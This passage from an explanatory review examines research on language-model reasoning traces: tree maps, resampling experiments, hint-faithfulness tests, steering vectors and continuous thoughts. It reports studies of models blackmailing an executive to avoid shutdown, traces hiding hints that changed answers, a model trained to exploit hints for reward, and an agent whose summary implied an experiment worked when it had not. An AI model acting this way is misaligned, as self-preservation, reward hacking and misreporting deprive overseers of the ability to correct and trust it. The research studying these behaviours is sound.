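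The choice of cues can affect comparisons between models. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a tree which of two models had written the trace. On MATH problems, it distinguished DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from Grok-3-mini-beta 93% of the time, from Seed-1.5-Thinking-pro 82% of the time, from QwQ-32B 71% of the time, and from DeepSeek-R1 68% of the time. Jiang and colleagues attribute these differences to the models' reasoning styles. However, they used a longer list of cues for Grok and Seed, including the common word "Now", so some of the difference may come from where the program cut the text.

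*REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is designed for people who want to inspect a trace. It also starts by cutting the trace at cue words, including "but" and "try another approach". A language model then groups neighbouring pieces into blocks and labels each block with a role, such as breaking the problem into parts, checking a result or backtracking. A reader can open a block to see the smaller steps inside it, such as recalling a fact or doing a calculation. In the example above, the failed pairing in A and B might form one block and the successful one in C another. LCoT2Tree would spread the same text over six nodes, because it places thoughts by how far they have progressed towards the answer.

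Zhang and colleagues tested how well five language models could produce these maps for 130 traces. On average, the models assigned the right role to 75% of the blocks, and their maps scored 69.7 out of 100 for similarity to the reference maps. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 79.5% and 72.3. These scores may be too high, because the researchers removed traces that mixed languages, traces with errors already in them, and cases with ambiguous errors. GPT-5.4 drafted the reference maps and people then reviewed them, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-5.4.

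The tool also looks for errors that the researchers planted in the traces. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it found 88% of the cases of overthinking, such as repeated checks, but only 48% of the logical errors.

### What the shape of a trace predicts

If trees capture something important about the search, they should help predict whether the answer is right. Jiang and colleagues collected about 2,000 responses from each of five models on each of four benchmarks, half of them correct. A classifier that used only response length predicted whether the answer was right with 69% accuracy on average, and one that used the tree reached 75%. The tree helped most on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, where it added 7 to 15 percentage points. It added less than 2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

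This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. Each node in the tree includes the number of tokens written so far, so the tree classifier also had length as an input. It was a neural network, while the length classifier was a logistic regression, which can only fit a probability of being right that steadily rises or steadily falls with length. The LiveCodeBench responses also came from just 167 problems. If attempts at the same problem appeared in both the training and test data, the classifier could have learned to recognise hard problems.

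In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on programming. They had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B predict a program's output, fill in missing code, and translate code into another language. They made harder versions of these tasks by chaining two or three programs, so that each program's output became the next one's input. Two other language models labelled the pieces of each trace and arranged them in a tree. The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on features of each trace's text and tree. They trained it only on traces from single programs (level 1) and tested it on all three levels.

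Fang and colleagues report accuracy of up to 89%, but on some tasks nearly every answer was right or nearly every answer was wrong, so always guessing the more common outcome would also score well there. The last column below shows the score from guessing this way, calculated from each model's overall accuracy on the task.

| Traces | Classifier (%) | Always guessing the common outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|
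| Output prediction, level 1, DeepSeek-R1 | 88 | 94 |
| Output prediction, level 1, QwQ-32B | 89 | 83 |
| Output prediction, level 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 79 |
| Missing code, level 1, DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 69 |
| Missing code, level 1, QwQ-32B | 79 | 51 |
| Missing code, level 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 84 |
| Missing code, level 3, QwQ-32B | 71 | 91 |

The traces clearly contain useful information about single-program missing-code tasks, especially for QwQ-32B. At level 3, the classifier did worse than the simple guess. Fang and colleagues also trained a classifier on traces from every level. On DeepSeek-R1's level 1 output predictions, it reached 94% accuracy but identified none of the wrong traces.

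Trace length and vocabulary variety were among the most informative features for both models on the missing-code task. Removing the tree features lowered accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's missing-code traces. Traces with more pieces and more nodes were more likely to be wrong. In code translation, deep trees did better than broad ones.

Fang and colleagues also used these features to choose traces for a second attempt, with advice added to the prompt. The improvement of "up to 80%" that they report is 16 successes among 20 retried output predictions by DeepSeek-R1. At level 2, the success rate fell to 11 out of 51. They retried only traces that they already knew were wrong, which someone without the answers couldn't do. They also give no results for a second attempt without the advice, so it is unclear how much the advice helped.

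### Failed branches and premature switching

Jiang and colleagues used a program to find the parts of each tree that most influenced the classifier, then looked for patterns in the wrong responses. In some trees, a single point had many alternatives or checks, or the model kept returning to the same step. In others, the model went straight to a late step with almost no branching, or skipped steps. Errors were therefore associated with both too much and too little branching. The researchers counted these patterns in 100 wrong responses, so the count doesn't show how often they occur in correct ones.

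A hard problem can cause both extra branches and a wrong answer. Suppose a model averages two branches on easy problems and gets 90% right, but averages ten on hard problems and gets 30% right. Across all the problems, more branches would predict failure, even if an extra branch never hurt the model's chances of solving any problem.

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes this source of error. Jiang and colleagues used their classifier to choose the best of ten attempts based on their trees. On a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, the attempts it chose from DeepSeek-32B were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the shortest attempts. These percentages would fit a set of 65 problems, so the difference may be only three problems. On MATH, choosing the attempt with the best tree gave 66%, well below the 80% from a majority vote. Weighting the votes by tree score raised the result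 to 82%, but the same weighting made no difference for QwQ-32B. The shape of a trace seems to add some information about whether its answer is right, but less than agreement with other attempts does.

The rule of choosing the shortest attempt comes from *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), a study of "underthinking", in which a model switches between approaches too early. A tree with many short branches might be a sign of underthinking, but it might equally come from a model that was right to drop a series of bad ideas. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether the abandoned branches could have led to a solution, which the tree doesn't show.

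Even among attempts at the same problem, it is uncertain whether extra branches cause wrong answers. A bad first idea can lead to both many branches and a wrong answer, without the branches causing the error. To show that a branch affected the answer, researchers need to change or remove it and check whether the answer changes.

### Whether a weaker model can continue the trace

A trace can have a clear structure and still leave out steps that a reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested for such gaps by having weaker models continue partial traces. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

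They first measured three kinds of efficiency:

- Length: the number of tokens or sentences.
- Redundancy: the share of sentences whose embedding is very similar to that of an earlier sentence.
- Backtracking: the number of sentences that another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies as backtracking.

A trace that consists only of "the answer is 5" would do very well on all three, so they added the continuation test. They cut each trace off at many points and gave each partial trace to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to complete. A trace's first-order transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy across all cut-off points. If a small model fails with 25% and 50% of the trace but succeeds with 75% and 100%, the score is 0.5.

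Second-order transfer utility is meant to measure whether the useful information is spread evenly through the trace. It is

−Σ h(x) log h(x) ÷ log n

where n is the number of cut-off points and h(x) is the share of traces for which the small model first succeeds at point x. With four cut-off points, it is 1 if first successes are equally common at all four and 0 if they always come at the same one. But h(x) combines many traces, so a model could score well even if each of its traces gave everything away in a single sentence, as long as that sentence came at a different point each time.

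The table shows the ranks for seven of the 12 models, where 1 is best.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Shortness | Low redundancy | Little backtracking | First-order transfer | Second-order transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
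| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and most efficient models have the least transferable traces, and report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer. GPT-OSS-120B fits this conclusion, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are among the most accurate models and rank first and third for transfer. Across the 12 models' overall ranks, the correlation is only about −0.17. The evidence for a trade-off between transfer and brevity is stronger, because longer traces tended to transfer better (correlation 0.68).

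Some of that advantage could come from traces that reach the answer early and then keep checking it, since a trace cut off at any later point would already contain the answer. When the researchers left out partial traces that contained the answer, the rankings stayed mostly similar, with an average correlation of 0.84 to the originals. A more serious limitation is that they tested continuation only on problems that all 12 models had solved, which are probably easier and require less search.

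Transfer also predicted how well a weak model could check the work. Roytburg and colleagues asked Phi-3-Mini to judge whether complete traces were correct. In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with better transfer scores, in tests with planted errors (a correlation of 0.90) and with natural ones (0.87). On the LSAT puzzles with planted errors, better transfer again went with fewer false alarms, but Phi-3-Mini did not catch more errors. On the science questions, transfer had no clear benefit once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that small models lack the knowledge to check scientific claims, however clearly a trace presents them.

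In mathematics, how well small models checked a trace also depended on whether its errors were planted or made by the model that wrote it. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed errors and false alarms, their checks of GPT-OSS-120B's traces scored 0.83 on planted errors but only 0.47 on the model's own. For DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 0.90 and 0.85. A test with planted errors can therefore make a model's traces look much easier to check than they are. Small models did the checking in these tests, and people may find different traces easy to follow.

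The study left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the traces. A weak model might find a summary easier to continue than the original trace, but that would provide little evidence about the original.

### Maps of long agent runs

An AI agent that works for hours makes many calls to a language model, along with searches and experiments, so the important branches may be whole lines of research. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace that displays these branches to a researcher who returns after the run has finished. The research goal is at the root of a tree, and each later node is one turn of the agent's work. The tree shows directions the agent ruled out, with its reasons, and directions it deferred, which remain open. A reader can trace a finding back to the decision that led to it, and from there to the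 goal.

To test the workspace, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on topics from their own work, one in Atlas and one in a standard interface with a chat panel and a document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, mostly papers. In a typical run, the agent deferred 22 directions and ruled out 6. The chat log in the standard interface recorded the same kinds of choices, so the two interfaces differed mainly in how easy those choices were to find.

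Participants gave Atlas a median of 6.0 out of 7 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the standard interface. Their median workload rating on a 20-point scale was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard interface. Eight participants treated the unused directions as possible next steps. However, Suh and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood a run, not whether they understood it correctly or caught more mistakes.

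Six participants then used Atlas for about a week. One of them saw from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset, although the chat summary had given the impression that the experiment had worked. Two others looked for why a branch had been chosen and couldn't find the reasons.

The tree depends on what the agent reports about itself. When the agent chooses a direction, its prompt requires it to list two or three deferred options, unless only one path is plausible, and to list ruled-out options separately. The prompt therefore partly determines the number of deferred branches, and the agent may not have seriously considered all of them. The agent may also make an important choice without listing it as a decision. In interviews before the study, one researcher described finding by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. If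 an agent doesn't report a choice like that, the researcher has to find it in the code.

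## Experiments that alter the written reasoning

Researchers can test whether a step affected the answer by deleting it, changing it, or having the model write it again, and comparing the answers. Suppose a model working on the 24 puzzle tries 8 − 2 = 6, gives up on it, and finds 11 − 5 = 6. If the model solves the puzzle just as often without the failed attempt in its text, the attempt probably contributed nothing, even though it looked like part of the search.

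### Resampling one sentence at a time

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of single sentences in traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence S, the procedure has four steps:

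1. Keep the trace up to and including S, have the model finish it 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the trace just before S and have the model finish it 100 times from there. The model now writes a sentence of its own, T, where S used to be.
3. Discard the continuations in which T means much the same as S, judging by the similarity of their embeddings.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers.

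The importance of S is the KL divergence between them:

importance(S) = KL(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of the continuations with sentence S and 20 in the rest, but without S it answers 19 in 30% and 20 in the rest. The importance of S is 0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ 0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7 ÷ 0.2), or 0.58. A sentence that doesn't change how often the model gives each answer scores zero. The score doesn't depend on whether the answers get better or worse, so a sentence that leads the model into a mistake can score as high as one that corrects a mistake.

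Sentences that set a plan or express uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered most, while calculations and recalled facts mattered less. An older test, which takes less compute, interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. By that test, calculations matter most. The tests probably differ because a calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, but the model would have done the calculation anyway once it had chosen a plan.

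One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially worked towards an answer of 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. The success rate of the resampled continuations fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The forced-answer test did not show the jump because the model had not yet done the conversion.

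This is good evidence that a written change of direction can change the result, but it comes mainly from ten problems and one model. The researchers also picked problems on which the answer varied. When a model nearly always solves a problem, almost every continuation ends in the right answer, so no sentence looks important. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of evaluating a logical expression, where a strong enough model gets the right answer from any point in the trace. The score would be near zero throughout, even if the model had used every step it wrote.

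Bogdan and colleagues also tried blocking later sentences from attending to a given one (attention is the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens). The resulting links between sentences agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20.

### One trace among many possible ones

A model that solves a problem half the time can reach right and wrong answers in many ways. Someone who reads a single trace can't tell whether the model usually reasons that way, or whether a given sentence was a turning point or one the model would have written sooner or later anyway. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is an inadequate basis for causal claims, and that researchers should study the distribution of traces a prompt can produce.

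Resampling can make a sentence seem unimportant even though its idea was essential, because the model may drop the idea at that point and write it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly, removing the idea each time it returns. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of removals needed. They also calculate a stricter importance score using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

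Macar and colleagues applied this method to a staged scenario in which a model handles a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader could easily take for the motive. But such sentences did not reappear after one to four removals, and removing them hardly affected the decision (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). They call this a null result, since the model could pursue survival without writing about it.

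Sentences that planned the threat scored higher, and the researchers describe them as critical decision points. That finding has a weakness that the null result for self-preservation doesn't, because the stricter score selects continuations by what happens later in them. A continuation that never mentions threatening the executive will rarely end in blackmail, so planning sentences would score high even if removing the original sentence had made no difference.

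### Edits the model would not have written

Many earlier experiments inserted handwritten sentences into a trace. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with sentences that the model itself produced at that point. To get these, they sampled many candidates and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They also tried sentences taken from other models and from the same model's other traces.

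In the blackmail scenario, the borrowed and handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text in 24% to 28% of cases, compared with 11% for the resampled ones. The gap was larger for the final decision. Borrowed and handwritten sentences mostly had effects near zero, while some resampled ones eliminated blackmail entirely. A model may ignore or correct a sentence that doesn't fit, so an idea that has no effect when written in by hand may still matter when the model arrives at it unprompted. The resampled sentences may differ in content as well as fit, because a doubt that the model writes itself may also contain the beginnings of a different plan.

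Edits can also fail because the trace repeats information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering single steps in otherwise complete traces gave only negative results, and attributes this to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from other steps. If two branches each lead to the right answer, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters.

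### "Decorative" steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, designed a score that allows for redundancy. They alter a step by making small random changes to its numbers, then have the model answer immediately. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

score = ½ × (|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|)

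Each effect is the change in the model's confidence in its original answer when the step changes. If altering a step lowers that confidence from 0.98 to 0.97 when the context is intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when it isn't, the score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.30), or 0.155. The step was redundant, but it could largely support the answer when the other steps failed.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is below 0.005. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In some cases, the model gave the wrong answer after the researchers altered earlier numbers, even though they left a correct check in place. Influential steps were rare. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored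 above 0.3.

"Decorative" is too strong a word for what the score detects. Because the model has to answer immediately, the score leaves out any effect that a step has on later steps. For example, the decision to convert 66666 to decimal could score close to zero. The model also would not have written the altered numbers itself, so a low score might mean that it noticed the error and used the right number. *Drop the Act* (2026) also relies on forced answers, and acknowledges that these detect when a correct answer becomes available but do not establish that the written reasoning caused it.

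Zhao and colleagues support their score by pruning steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces. The model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but quickly lost accuracy when they removed high-scoring ones. So the model can answer from the remaining text, but it might never have written that text without the removed steps.

They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on pruned traces, and report that this shortened its reasoning on MATH by 66% with no loss of accuracy. In their table, however, the average fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of 33%.

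### Reflection after a first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then write "Wait" and go over the problem again. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted how often this helps in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems and had a language model mark every line that stated a candidate answer. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they checked. The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection.

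More than 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer as before or with another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is. A model that gets a problem right and then checks its answer nine times adds nine confirmations to the count, and models reflected more on the easier problems, where there was less to correct. Intervening on the reasoning gives a better estimate of how much reflection helps. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the easiest benchmark, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled. Some of the loss may be due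 to the detector stopping the model at a line that was not an answer.

This definition of reflection excludes anything the model tries before its first answer, so the study doesn't show that backtracking during the search is useless. Bogdan and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that backtracking and "aha" moments occur almost exclusively in responses where the model's activations indicate a large shift in its expected answer.

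Training on reflections helps mainly by improving a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues cut correct traces after the first, second, and up to the sixth candidate answer, and trained two models on equal amounts of each kind of text. Models trained on traces cut after the sixth answer scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces cut after the first, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. It made no difference whether the training data included more traces in which the model corrects a mistake. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a 7-billion-parameter model, raising the accuracy of its first answers by 7.7 points and the benefit of its reflections by 0.1.

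### Hints that the trace leaves out

Other experiments alter the question and check whether the trace mentions the change. Researchers at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer or a note in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit such hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

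*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that this test counts incomplete accounts as false. A trace compresses a very large computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to omit some of the influences on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and in every setting at least 80% of the traces failed. They then ran other tests on the failed traces.

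One test replaces the whole trace with an ellipsis. If the answer changes, the trace affected it and counts as faithful. More than 20% of the failed traces passed this test in many settings, and up to 60% did in one. Another test trains the model to unlearn a single step and checks whether its answer changes. At least half of the suitable failed traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed this second test. In a smaller follow-up with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, the share of failed traces that passed the ellipsis test ranged from almost none in some settings to 72%.

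Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces per question and adapted pass@k to estimate the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this estimate reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B with 16 traces but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. For hints in metadata or visual marks, sampling more traces hardly raised the estimate for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness.

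The sampling test is the weakest part of their reply, because the chance of at least one mention grows with the number of traces sampled, k, whenever a mention is possible. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would have an 89% chance of including at least one mention, yet someone reading a single trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The language model that looked for mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. The researchers reran the ellipsis and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held, but they don't report such a rerun for the sampling test. Brevity also can't fully explain why traces omit hints, because in the Anthropic study the traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

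Their causal argument is stronger. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the trace:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted trace) − p(original question, original trace)

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, and the hinted trace is one the model wrote after seeing the hint. If p is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted trace, 0.30 with only the hint in the question, and 0.35 with only the hinted trace, the direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the professor never appeared in the traces. However, some traces contain an answer before they end, and the model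 may just copy it.

### Hint tests on newer models

Young tested 12 open-weight models with the six kinds of hint from the Anthropic study, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 53.9% for hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

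The 12 models included DeepSeek-R1, and even the lowest rate among them was slightly above the 39% that DeepSeek-R1 scored in the Anthropic study. Rates from different studies are hard to compare, though, because they depend on how researchers identify an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for the agreement hints two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The ranking of models within a study is therefore more informative than any single percentage. The 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also describes only one model from early 2025, and Young tested no Anthropic models.

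A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it when they answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and focus on the question. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

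*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than ordinary language models do, so even low rates may be an improvement.

### Influence without an accurate report

Macar and colleagues examined how a hint affects a model's reasoning when the reasoning never mentions it. They found 40 questions on which a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model the first sentence of that trace, then the first two, and so on. From each point, the model finished the trace 100 times.

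The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the professor's answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, so copying a stated answer at the end can't explain all of it. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that the hint slightly biases which facts the model recalls and whether it backtracks, and that these small biases add up. If they are right, a monitor may find no false sentence to flag, because each step is plausible and the model has only explored less in one direction. They chose the traces by hand, one per question, so it is unclear how common this pattern is.

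*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a thought into the model's reasoning trace. The thought tells the model to leave an expected name, such as Einstein, out of its answer and gives either a mild or an outrageous reason. The researchers then test whether the model will disclose why the name is missing. As the title indicates, the inserted text changed the answers, and the models did not disclose its influence.

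A sentence can cause a decision and still give a misleading account of it. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a different ethnicity or gender. The traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender. But sentences describing a candidate as overqualified, for instance, made a rejection more likely, and the name affected which kinds of sentence the model wrote. In a statistical analysis of eight résumés, these sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women's and White men's names, although the result was significant for only five of the eight. Deleting "overqualified" from a trace might well change the decision, but it would not show that the candidate's name had made the model more likely to write that word.

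## Measurements of search inside the network

The hint experiments showed that a trace can omit something that changed the answer. A model can also compare alternatives without writing anything. To study either case, researchers examine the model's activations. At each layer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which researchers treat as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

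A probe is a simple formula that estimates from those numbers whether some piece of information is present, such as whether the model is about to backtrack. A steering vector is a direction in the same space. While the model writes, researchers add the vector to the activations or subtract it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Directions that control backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, extracted steering vectors from three models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. The models worked through 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages where they changed approach, expressed doubt and so on. The vector for each behaviour is

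v = average activation where the behaviour occurs − average activation overall

If activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) where the model backtracks and (1, 1) overall, v would be (2, 0). The first average also included the token just before the behaviour began, to capture the decision to change course. (Zeng and colleagues built the directions for their training method in a similar way.) The researchers then estimated, for each vector, the layer where adding it would most change the next-token probabilities, and usually chose one near the middle.

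On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The uncertainty vector had a similar effect on expressions of doubt. Venhoff and colleagues plot these effects without stating their sizes. They measured how often each behaviour occurred, but not whether the models solved more tasks.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated where the backtracking direction comes from. They ran 300 traces written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B through both that model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a vector from each model's activations. The vectors worked best when they were computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The activations therefore already contain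 something relevant to the change of course before the model writes "Wait".

The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and random directions in so many dimensions would score close to 0. Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed a representation the base model already had.

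This fits the view that training mostly draws on abilities already in the base model, but the reasoning model in this experiment learned by imitation, so the result provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. The base model's vector also came from reading another model's traces. That vector might represent something like "this approach is failing", which would help a model predict any text in which a writer changes their mind.

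Calling the behavior "backtracking" overstates the evidence that the vector controls real changes of approach. Ward and colleagues measured only the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which is a rough guide to such changes. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though less than the vector did.

The direction was also a poor probe for backtracking. It was active through much of the reasoning, even where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. A developer could use the direction to make this model backtrack more, but not to predict when it will backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect that several directions work together.

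### Holding several branches in one vector

Coconut, a method from 2024, lets a model reason without writing a token at each step. It feeds the last layer's activations, which would normally determine the next word, straight back into the model as the next input, called a continuous thought. During training, continuous thoughts gradually replace the written steps of example solutions. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess, explains that a continuous thought can in principle represent several possible next steps at once, because it need not correspond to a single word.

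A small graph shows how this could help. Suppose its arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, and the question is whether E or G can be reached from A. A written search might go from A to B to D, find a dead end, return to A, and go through C to E.

Now give each node its own position in a list of seven numbers, in the order A to G. Starting from A, the continuous thoughts could be:

| Step | Vector | Nodes it represents |
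|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | A |
| 1 | (0, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0) | B and C |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0, ½, ½, 0, 0) | D and E |

Each step follows every arrow out of the current nodes, so the search never has to choose between B and C, and the dead end at D doesn't delay it. After two steps, the entry for E is ½ and the entry for G is 0, so the answer is E. Researchers call this combined representation of the branches a superposition. Someone who knew how the vectors encode nodes could tell which nodes the search had reached, but couldn't tell from the last vector alone that it had reached E through C.

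*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives a more complete construction, in which a two-layer transformer solves this kind of problem in D continuous thoughts. D is the graph's diameter, the length of the longest shortest route between any two nodes. For transformers with a fixed number of layers that reason in written steps, the best known result needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes. With 100 nodes and a diameter of 5, that is 5 thoughts versus roughly 10,000 written steps. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many, and the paper lists this as an open question.

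### Whether models use continuous thoughts this way

A construction proves that some set of weights can do the search, but training may produce a different solution. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested this on ProsQA, invented logic puzzles that amount to finding a route through a graph. They removed the continuous thoughts from trained models and checked whether the models could still answer.

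| Model | Written steps (% correct) | Continuous thoughts (% correct) | Continuous thoughts removed (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | – | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | – | 91.2 | 34.1 |

The fine-tuned models were ordinary language models later trained to use continuous thoughts. They did better than versions that wrote out their steps, but this is weak evidence for superposition because removing the thoughts lowered their scores by at most one percentage point. When the researchers converted each of GPT-2's continuous thoughts into word probabilities, the final answer dominated from the first thought onward. The model had apparently learned a shortcut that produced the answer while it was reading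 the question. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) likewise concludes that Coconut's continuous thoughts act mainly as placeholders and that its gains may come from shortcuts.

The models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles did need their continuous thoughts, and scored 13.8% without them. Guessing between two candidate answers would score about 50%, so removing the thoughts seems to have done more than stop the search. These models had learned to name the first node on the route after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With no thoughts, they may have named the wrong node.

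The word probabilities are more direct evidence. At intermediate steps, the correct next node had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. Superposition would produce this pattern, but so would mere uncertainty about the next step. A stronger test would remove one neighbour from the vector and check whether the model also lost all the nodes beyond it.

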